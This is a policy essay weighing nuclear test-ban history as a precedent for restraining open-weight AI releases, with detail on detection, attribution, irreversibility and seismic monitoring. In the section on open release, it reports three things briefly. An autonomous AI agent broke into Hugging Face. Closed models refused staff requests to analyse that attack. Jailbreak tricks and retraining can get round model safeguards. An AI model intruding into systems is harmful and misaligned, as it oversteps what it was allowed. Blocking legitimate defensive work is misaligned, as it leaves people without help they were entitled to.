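# Nuclear test bans as a precedent for restraining open-weight AI releases

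## Nuclear tests and open-weight releases: what is seen and what cannot be undone

A nuclear test explosion is a nuclear detonation that a state sets off to learn how a weapon works or to show that it works. An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download them. The two have almost nothing in common technically, but they share two properties that matter to anyone who wants fewer of either. Outsiders can usually tell when one has happened, and nobody can undo it.

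States used to carry out about forty nuclear tests a year. They have carried out ten since the autumn of 1996, even though the treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force. Whether the causes of that restraint could also keep AI developers from publishing dangerous weights is an open question, and few authors have asked it in this form. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) draws on nuclear history, but its precedent is the American practice of sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia, in which rivals cooperated without either giving anything up. The comparison with test bans mostly has to be reconstructed from two separate literatures.

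### Why states test

The main technical reason for testing is to develop more advanced designs. A state can be fairly sure that a simple fission bomb will work untested, as the United States was of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945. States usually progress from simple fission bombs to "boosted" designs, which add a little fusion fuel, and then to two-stage thermonuclear weapons, which give far more explosive power for their weight, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium*, a December 2025 paper from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the test ban. A state that wanted thermonuclear warheads light enough for long-range missiles would probably not trust them without several tests of some kilotons each (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

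Warheads also age, and a government may want proof that the old ones still work. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that President Trump gave this reason in November 2025 when he said the United States would test again. The directors of the American weapons laboratories consider nuclear explosions unnecessary for this. They rely on stockpile stewardship, which keeps warheads reliable through simulation, inspection and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

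States also test to display their capability, and a state that tests for this reason does not want to hide the test. India's first test, in 1974, demonstrated that the country could build a bomb. In May 2020 senior US officials discussed a "rapid test" as a way to press Russia and China in arms talks, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Arms Control Association.

### How testing stopped

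India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a worldwide ban on nuclear tests in 1954. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a moratorium, a declared halt that any of them could end without breaking a treaty. It collapsed in 1961. President Kennedy then sought a complete ban, but the Americans and Soviets could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground. President Carter sought a complete ban again from 1977 to 1980, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations.

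A comprehensive test ban became possible at the end of the Cold War. According to the Arms Control Association, a protest movement in Kazakhstan pushed Moscow into closing its Semipalatinsk test site and declaring a one-year moratorium in October 1991. American campaigners used the Soviet moratorium to get a matching one through Congress, which President Bush reluctantly signed in 1992 and President Clinton extended in 1993. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, began in Geneva in January 1994. In 1995 the United States backed the "zero yield" reading, under which the treaty bans any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

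| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Moratorium of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain; the Soviet Union resumes testing in 1961 |
| 1963 | PTBT |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: the United States and the Soviet Union agree to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons |
| 24 October 1990 | Last Soviet test |
| 1991 | Last British test |
| 23 September 1992 | Last US test |
| 1996 | Last French and last Chinese test |
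| 24 September 1996 | CTBT opens for signature |
| 1998 | India and Pakistan test within weeks of each other |
| 2006–17 | North Korea carries out six tests |
| Late 2026 | CTBT has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, with 35 of the 44 that it needs to enter into force |

*Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) gives the date of the last Soviet test. The treaty's status comes from the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for the CTBT and runs its monitoring network. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer on the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gave the same count in November.

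The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 tests by eight states: 1,030 American, 715 Soviet, 210 French, 45 British, 45 Chinese, six North Korean, three Indian and two Pakistani. A single test can include several charges; the last Soviet one set off eight. Only ten tests came after the treaty opened for signature: two of India's three, both of Pakistan's and all of North Korea's. The other 2,046 took place in the fifty-one years before. In 2026 Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, gave the UN General Assembly a consistent figure of fewer than twelve tests in three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Both counts cover only known tests, so they would not include an explosion too small for anyone to notice.

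All five of the older nuclear powers had conducted their last test before the CTBT opened for signature, so its legal force cannot explain why they stopped. The prospect of a treaty plainly affected the timing, though. During the negotiations, France and China both announced that they needed some final tests to gather enough data to stop for good.

### What a developer publishes

Training an AI model produces its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training takes a great deal of computing, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without training it again from scratch. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", since many developers publish weights but withhold the training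 data and much of the code.

The alternative is hosted access, in which people use a model on the developer's servers and never receive the weights. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 this way. The developer can then watch for misuse, ban users, repair failed safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls. But published weights let users do things that hosted access does not: keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and count on a model that no provider will change or discontinue.

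Hedlin names GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen among the most capable open-weight models as of September 2026. All are Chinese, made by Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba respectively. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies that make their money from hosted access also publish weights, usually of less capable models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, whose weights it kept on its servers. GPT-5 scores nine points higher on the index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

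Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, though the exact number is disputed. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, scored 159.4. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had estimated the lag at around three months.

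*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, dated 3 December 2026. It takes each open-weight leader's score on another composite index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day because no open-weight model overtook it. Differences in measurement date may therefore explain some of the spread between published estimates. All of the estimates may also be too low, since laboratories can reach a score privately well before they offer the model to anyone.

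The ability to attack computer systems is measured separately. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months before it, and got as far in a long simulated attack on a company network as one released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on Epoch AI's own cyber index. The tests differ, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened since the summer.

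When the frontier moves quickly, open-weight models can be only a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But once that time has passed, a developer that holds back its weights might see a competitor publish an equivalent model.

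### Three steps of detection

Calling an act detectable can mean that outsiders see it happen, that they know who did it, or that they know it broke a rule. An agreement needs all three. This division is a reconstruction, but it is useful because nuclear tests and open-weight releases do equally well on the first two and run into trouble on the third.

Detecting a nuclear test takes instruments. The CTBTO's International Monitoring System (IMS) records seismic waves, underwater sound and infrasound, which is too low for humans to hear, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six North Korean tests, and in July 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Very small explosions are harder to detect, and a state could try to muffle a larger one by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal.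 An open-weight release can be seen without such a network because the developer announces it and puts the files on a public site, which is why Raschka could date each release to the day. Observers could miss a theft or private transfer of weights, in which someone else obtains the same files without their being published.

Attribution is seldom difficult either. An underground test needs a prepared site, and seismic records show whose territory that site is on, whereas the location of an explosion over the open ocean would not point to any government. Developers put their names on their releases because they want credit and customers. But anyone can alter a published model and republish it, perhaps anonymously, and it is then unclear whether the original developer or the person who altered it should be responsible for what the new version does.

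An act breaks a rule only if the rule binds the actor. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, other countries knew what they had done, but the tests did not breach a test ban because neither country had joined a treaty against underground tests. Even where a rule applies, it can be hard to tell whether an act close to the limit broke it. The zero-yield standard forbids experiments that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction but allows those that stop just short, and the two can look alike from a distance. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump said that Russia and China were testing without talking about it. Both countries deny this, and a week after Trump's statement, Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic Command said that neither was conducting nuclear tests.

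There is hardly any rule yet that an open-weight AI release could break. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when developers may publish the weights of an advanced model, so one company can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. The obvious candidate for a standard is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which a developer or regulator says a model must not be released. But a model's ability can't be determined by inspecting its files. Someone has to test it, and the result varies with the effort put into testing. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its testers did not work on drawing out the models' full ability.

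A pre-release commitment (a promise about testing, notice or restraint that applies before weights are published) looks easier to check. Outsiders can see whether a developer gave notice, though they can see much less of its testing. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework had never promised to make assessments public. Observers knew what Meta had released and when, but could not tell whether it had followed its own rules.

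### What each act leaves behind

Nuclear tests leave fallout behind. Of the 2,056 tests, 528 took place in the atmosphere. Kazakhstan's authorities calculate that fallout from the Semipalatinsk site reached more than 1.3 million people, according to Kommersant's *Конференция стран—участниц ДЗЯО пройдет без представителей ядерных держав*. Testing underground keeps most of the radioactive material in the rock, so the PTBT prevented much of this harm while allowing weapons programmes to continue.

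A test also yields data, which the testing state keeps and which give it a lasting advantage over a state that has none. The data can also make it easier to stop testing, as the French and Chinese requests for one last series suggest. Finally, a test sends a political signal to everybody. Pakistan tested within weeks of India in 1998, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in 2026 that any resumption could set off further tests elsewhere. Answering a forbidden act by doing the same thing is usually called a reply in kind. A government cannot withdraw the signal, but it can soften it afterwards, and both India and Pakistan have since observed moratoria.

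Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can download them, pass on copies and run them on private machines, and the developer cannot recall them. Others can also remove the developer's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Licence terms do not make a release reversible either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adapted its models anyway. The benefits of publication are also permanent, which is part of the appeal of open release.

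Both acts are irreversible, but a nuclear test doesn't give anyone a warhead. The tester learns something, and everyone else learns that it has done so. An open-weight release gives the capability itself to everyone with suitable hardware. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were already public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Once the weights are published, using that ability no longer requires Z.ai's consent.

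A ban on releases therefore seems more fragile than a ban on tests. North Korea has tested six times and no other state has resumed testing, so the others' restraint has kept its value. If one developer published a model that could do grave harm, its competitors would achieve very little by withholding models of similar ability, though withholding more capable models would still be useful. A release ban might have to work as a series of delays, each with its own threshold, whereas the CTBT sets a single permanent one.

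### Two views and five questions

Few writers compare nuclear test bans directly with restraint on open-weight releases, so the two views of the precedent given here are partly reconstructions. On the hopeful view, the test ban shows that rivals can give up a visible and irreversible act for decades without a treaty in force, and AI developers and their governments could do the same. On the sceptical view, states stopped testing for reasons specific to nuclear weapons, and a nuclear test and an open-weight release are only superficially alike.

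The disagreement is over five questions. Can outsiders tell a breach from a permitted act when the limit is defined by a model's abilities rather than by a nuclear chain reaction? Can any response to detection deter a breach, given that retaliating in kind would mean another dangerous release? Do states and developers still need to do what the ban would forbid? The older nuclear powers stopped after more than two thousand tests, whereas AI developers may have new commercial reasons to publish each model. Do promises and public disapproval restrain anyone without a court or penalty to enforce them, as they appear to have done with testing since 1996? And can a ban work when there are holdouts, meaning states or developers that could do the restricted act but have not joined the agreement?

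## The case that the nuclear precedent misleads

Critics of the nuclear precedent make two arguments. Some accept that developers should hold back certain models but deny that nuclear history shows how to achieve this. Others deny that publishing weights is harmful, which would make a test ban the wrong model to follow. Few in either group discuss test bans. Most are responding to a proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. Only some of their objections also apply to a ban on a visible act, such as testing a bomb or publishing weights.

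### Objections to the nuclear model

Much of the criticism concerns nuclear material. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both suggested an agency for AI along the lines of the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI is software and has no equivalent to the special materials a bomb requires. Inspectors can find the tiniest traces of such materials, which include plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China.

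A test ban doesn't depend on controlling material. The five older nuclear powers kept their plutonium and warheads when they stopped testing, and the IMS detects explosions without searching for uranium. A ban on open-weight releases would likewise let a developer keep its chips and its model, and would forbid only one use of them. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a state can hardly hide a nuclear test, but a developer can hide its work on a new model. That is a serious problem for a pause in development but much less of one for a ban on open release, because a developer can't hide a model that anyone can download.

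Other objections do carry over. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI has no line between peaceful and military use. A power reactor can run without the bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium separation that a weapon needs, so inspectors know what to look for. An AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Their comparison is again with controls on nuclear material and facilities, and the CTBT avoided the difficulty by banning every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. A ban on every open-weight release would be equally simple, but it would block many harmless models. If the ban covered only dangerous models, someone would have to decide which those are, and the lack of a line between peaceful and military use would again be a problem.

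Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees as its performance improves. They were writing about weapons, but their argument implies that nothing in the technology itself shows where to put a threshold for releases.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He is unusual in mentioning nuclear tests specifically. He writes that nuclear programmes result in physical objects or "feasibly trackable events", such as tests, while AI development results in digital assets such as weights and code. This contrast is weaker for open-weight models, because publishing the weights is also a trackable event.

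Vermeer's history of encryption is more damaging. US export controls failed to keep encryption software from spreading. The government could not stop open-source programs, and free-speech protections cast doubt on its right to try. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any measure that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, as a ban on open-weight releases would.

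Encryption was an especially hard case, though. Vermeer rates its barriers to entry as low, so the government faced many possible publishers, whereas few developers can train a model near the frontier. That advantage doesn't last, as Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Often a gaming chip in a laptop can do a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

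Toner's example is about material, but the objection applies equally to a ban on an act, because the number of people able to commit the act keeps growing. Nothing similar has happened with nuclear testing, which only eight states have ever carried out. She still favours delay over publishing everything at once, because it gives society an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

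The critics also doubt that enough people agree about the danger. Afina and Lewis point out that fear of nuclear war drove arms control, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion from the record of scientific moratoria. In the 1970s geneticists around the world, a small community with a shared view of the risks, voluntarily halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safeguards. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer allows that an incident that made the public starkly aware of the danger might change this.

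This objection applies to a ban on releases as well as to limits on material or tests, because any restraint needs some agreement on what it is for. The evidence has grown since these critics wrote. Epoch AI's finding that an open-weight model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks is more concrete than most of what was available in 2023. But it is still evidence of a means of attack, which is far from a catastrophe like Hiroshima.

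A newer objection is about timing. The US government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises such steps, arguing that restrictions imposed just before release do nothing to slow the frontier. The comparison with nuclear testing strengthens this objection. A test ban can sometimes prevent a dangerous capability from existing, because a state has reason to distrust new designs it cannot test. A developer publishes weights only after the model is finished, so a release ban can limit who has the capability but can't prevent it from existing.

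### What survives of the analogy

Defenders of the analogy reply that its critics expect too much of it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers use it for concepts to describe rivalry, to identify approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She argues that it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of studying test bans, but it gives no reason to expect that copying one would work.

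Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear precedent but come closer to supporting a ban on an act. They write that states can restrain how they use a technology even when they cannot contain it. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyber operations to steal intellectual property, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, which helped it to last as the technology changed. A test ban also restricts an act, as would a release ban, although the parties to a release ban would have to answer for the actions of private companies.

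McNamara (2024) takes a middle position in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. He recommends graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which one power makes a voluntary concession and then keeps working to get the others to match it. He does not apply it to nuclear testing, but the Soviet moratorium of 1991 and the American one that followed fit the pattern well. McNamara also hopes that stigma could discourage dangerous AI as it has discouraged nuclear proliferation. He doubts that it would be enough, because AI is easier to replicate and governments would first have to agree on which of its many dangers to stigmatise.

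### The case for open release

Many people who build on open-weight models reject the nuclear comparison. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, calls these models infrastructure. He objects to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likening its models to a nuclear bomb. On this view, the proper precedent for an open-weight release is open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) makes the comparison to open-source software at length. Its 25 signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Mozilla.

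One claimed benefit of open weights is outside research. The signatories argue that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many teams can examine an open one, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. People whose main concern is safety accept part of this argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists easier safety research among the benefits of open weights.

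Another is competition. Any company with servers can host a published model, so hosts undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of the computing. Frank cites Lindy, an AI assistant company that saved money by switching from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. Critics of restrictions suspect that the large closed developers want protection from this kind of switch. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn that safety rules could entrench the biggest companies.

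Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, gives a striking example. In July of that year an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share models. When the company's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. The incident shows that AI can do real damage, but the attacking AI turned out to belong to OpenAI, a company best known for closed models.

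Amodei answered the industry letter within days, in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models as a category. But he disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, it might help attackers more, because a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and believes the tests would have to be global to be effective. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells hosted access to its models and Nvidia sells the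 chips on which open-weight models run.

### National influence

Many American writers think the strongest argument against following the nuclear precedent is that China also releases open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, people will adopt the best models wherever they come from. If so, an American ban would leave open-weight models in circulation and change only who makes them. Hedlin thinks this would make the world less safe, because American laboratories are better placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

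The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation, in return for an exemption from antitrust law. The laboratories want Congress to grant the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. The trade is close to the reverse of a test ban, since the parties would be promising to release models. Yet the institute accepts that some models should not be published, and it says that the range of models strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to release may be narrow.

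The evaluation would also have to cover more than the model as released. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI study in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But such results don't reveal much about what happens after publication, because users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that whatever justifies government review of closed models also justifies it for open ones, though some people conclude that reviewing open models is pointless. The Singapore Consensus points to a way of reviewing them, which is to judge the worst case by testing a model after deliberately retraining it for harm.

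Hedlin accepts that nobody can take back a published model, but he still wants the United States to build frontier open-weight models. His boldest argument is that this would make an agreement with China easier. If both countries had such models, each would give up something comparable in an agreement. A country that proposed limits without having such models would seem to be trying to hobble its rival. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars, payable on delivery, to developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards.

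Nuclear history gives Hedlin some support. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Hedlin's route to an agreement would be harder to undo than an arms build-up. Models that the United States published to strengthen its bargaining position would stay in circulation, whereas a state can dismantle warheads it built for the same purpose. His proposal therefore depends heavily on his safety standards.

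### Risk compared with what?

Defenders of open release also argue that alarm about a new model often comes from judging it in isolation. They focus on marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, publishing a model that gives criminals nothing new does little harm, even if its abilities sound alarming.

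OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b seems to have added very little biological risk, because DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were already open to everyone and had similar abilities. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biological work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and that the DeepSeek and Moonshot models did about as well. Those two are a better baseline for added risk than the closed model, because OpenAI keeps control of the closed model.

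The same results also cast doubt on another of Frank's arguments, that tacit expertise, laboratory access and materials limit biological misuse far more than information does. On this test of tacit knowledge, the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so tacit expertise looks like a lower barrier than he suggests. Frank's barriers still matter, because answering questions is not the same as working in a laboratory, and a model supplies neither equipment nor materials.

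The usual reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases add up. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the danger to that facing a frog in slowly heating water, since each release adds only a little risk until developers have published something that nobody would have accepted at the outset. Open-weight releases are particularly prone to this because they are permanent, so each one raises the baseline for judging the next. Fallout from atmospheric testing accumulated in a similar way, and the PTBT banned all such tests regardless of how much each would add to the total.

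A comparison made at release can also go out of date, since users may later retrain the model or find new ways around its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes predefined triggers for repeating the evaluation, and reserves the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models. The marginal-risk argument is a good defence for developers who follow others, but it is weakest for these models because nothing equivalent is available yet. How much risk open-weight models add overall remains unclear, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges.

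Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to release restrictions even where the added risk is real. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that such restrictions burden the maker of a tool, and the public that could benefit from it, for harms other people commit. They would rather put the effort into resilience: finding and fixing software flaws, protecting hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting access might gain only a few months. But resilience takes time to build, so even a few months would help if defenders used them. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that evaluations before release, if done well, could help defenders prepare.

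### Who gains from the act

Nuclear tests differ from open-weight releases in who carries out the dangerous act and who benefits. A state that tests a nuclear weapon performs the dangerous act itself and keeps most of the benefit, while other people mainly get fallout and a greater risk of war. Testers have sometimes claimed a broader purpose. India described its 1974 device as a "peaceful nuclear explosive", as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts, but the knowledge of how to build it stayed with India.

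A developer that publishes weights gives away much of the benefit. Lindy cut its costs by using a model it had not paid to train, and Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in. Attackers get the same files on the same terms. Any harm may fall on people who never used the model and live far from its developer.

A country that never meant to test gave up nothing by supporting the CTBT, but a ban on open-weight releases would deny new models to companies, universities and governments that have never trained one, so they would have reason to resist it. A high threshold would reduce their losses because they could still use all models below it. For models above the threshold, the governments imposing the ban might have to offer them something in return, such as guaranteed hosted access at a reasonable price.

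## Can a breach be told from a permitted act?

The test ban covers every nuclear explosion, but monitors have to tell one from earthquakes, mining blasts and the small experiments that weapons laboratories may legally conduct. They can do this reliably for explosions above about 500 tonnes of TNT but often can't for smaller ones, as a dispute between the United States and China showed in 2026.

### How the network identifies a test

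The 337 facilities planned for the IMS use four technologies.

| Technology | Planned facilities | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

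All ten tests since the treaty opened for signature took place underground, where seismic stations matter most. The ground is never still, so a station first has to pick a signal out of the background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software compares the average strength of the shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays of several sensors, whose recordings can be combined to strengthen the signal relative to the noise. In theory the improvement is the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 would be four times as sensitive as a single sensor, but the gain is smaller in practice.

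The next step is to locate the source. An earthquake or explosion sends out compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, and slower shear waves, which move it from side to side. The gap between their arrivals grows with distance, so analysts can estimate the distance to the source from one station's records. They can estimate its location from arrival times at three or more stations. The CTBTO's data centre searches for the location and time that best fit all the arrivals, and analysts then review the results. About 60 per cent of the events in the final bulletin start from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest. The completed network should have at least three primary stations within about 2,200 kilometres (20 degrees) of any point on the Earth's surface.

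Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing its compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, whereas a slipping fault produces relatively more shear waves. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared the two kinds of wave for North Korea's six tests and for six aftershocks of the last two tests. The explosions and aftershocks differed by 20 standard deviations or more. They caution that the result may not apply to natural earthquakes in the same area.

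Another method reconstructs how the rock moved at the source of a seismic event. *Properties of three seismic events in September 2017* (2017) uses a scale on which 1 is a pure explosion and −1 is a pure collapse. North Korea's sixth test scored 0.85, and the cave-in that followed scored −0.92. A third, much smaller event looked mostly like slip on a fault.

Some earthquakes are harder than others to tell from explosions, including one near China's Lop Nur test site in 2003. *Hypothesis Tests on Rayleigh Wave Radiation Pattern Shapes* (2021), a theoretical study, found that a method based on surface waves needed 24 sensors to screen out an earthquake of this type about as well as 12 could screen out an easier one. Larger events are also much easier to identify. A magnitude 4.8 event close to Lop Nur in February 2022 was recorded across central Asia, and *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*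 (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the recordings resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past tests.

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. To prove that, monitors need to detect radionuclides, the radioactive products of fission. Some of these are gases, which may seep out through cracks in the rock and drift to a sampling station. If a test leaks nothing, monitors won't have this proof.

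Inspectors could look for evidence at the site itself, but only once the treaty is in force. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) lists the other tools that are unavailable until then. A government could demand an explanation from another, directly or through the CTBTO. Governments could also give voluntary notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes so that nobody mistook them for nuclear ones. Even with the treaty in force, the CTBTO would supply the data and its member states would judge what had happened.

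### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The difficulty of telling earthquakes from explosions largely determined what the first test ban covered. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 stations on land, with some on ships, could monitor a complete ban down to explosions of about five kilotons. But new data from American underground tests soon showed that the signals were weaker than the scientists had assumed, so many more earthquakes each year would look like possible tests. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, proposed that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could reduce its seismic signal several hundredfold, a theory known as decoupling.

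The Americans wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious events, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year, but the Soviets were offering three at most. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest. Tests in the atmosphere could be detected without inspectors because they spread radioactive material that other countries could sample from outside. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, this sampling was then the main method of detection.

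### The network's record and its limits

The monitoring network is now far better than anything the negotiators of 1963 had. Floyd wrote in *Less testing was a choice* (August 2026) that it can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, about three per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six North Korean tests, which suggests that it can detect ordinary tests. This is weaker evidence that it can detect concealed ones, because North Korea announced its tests.

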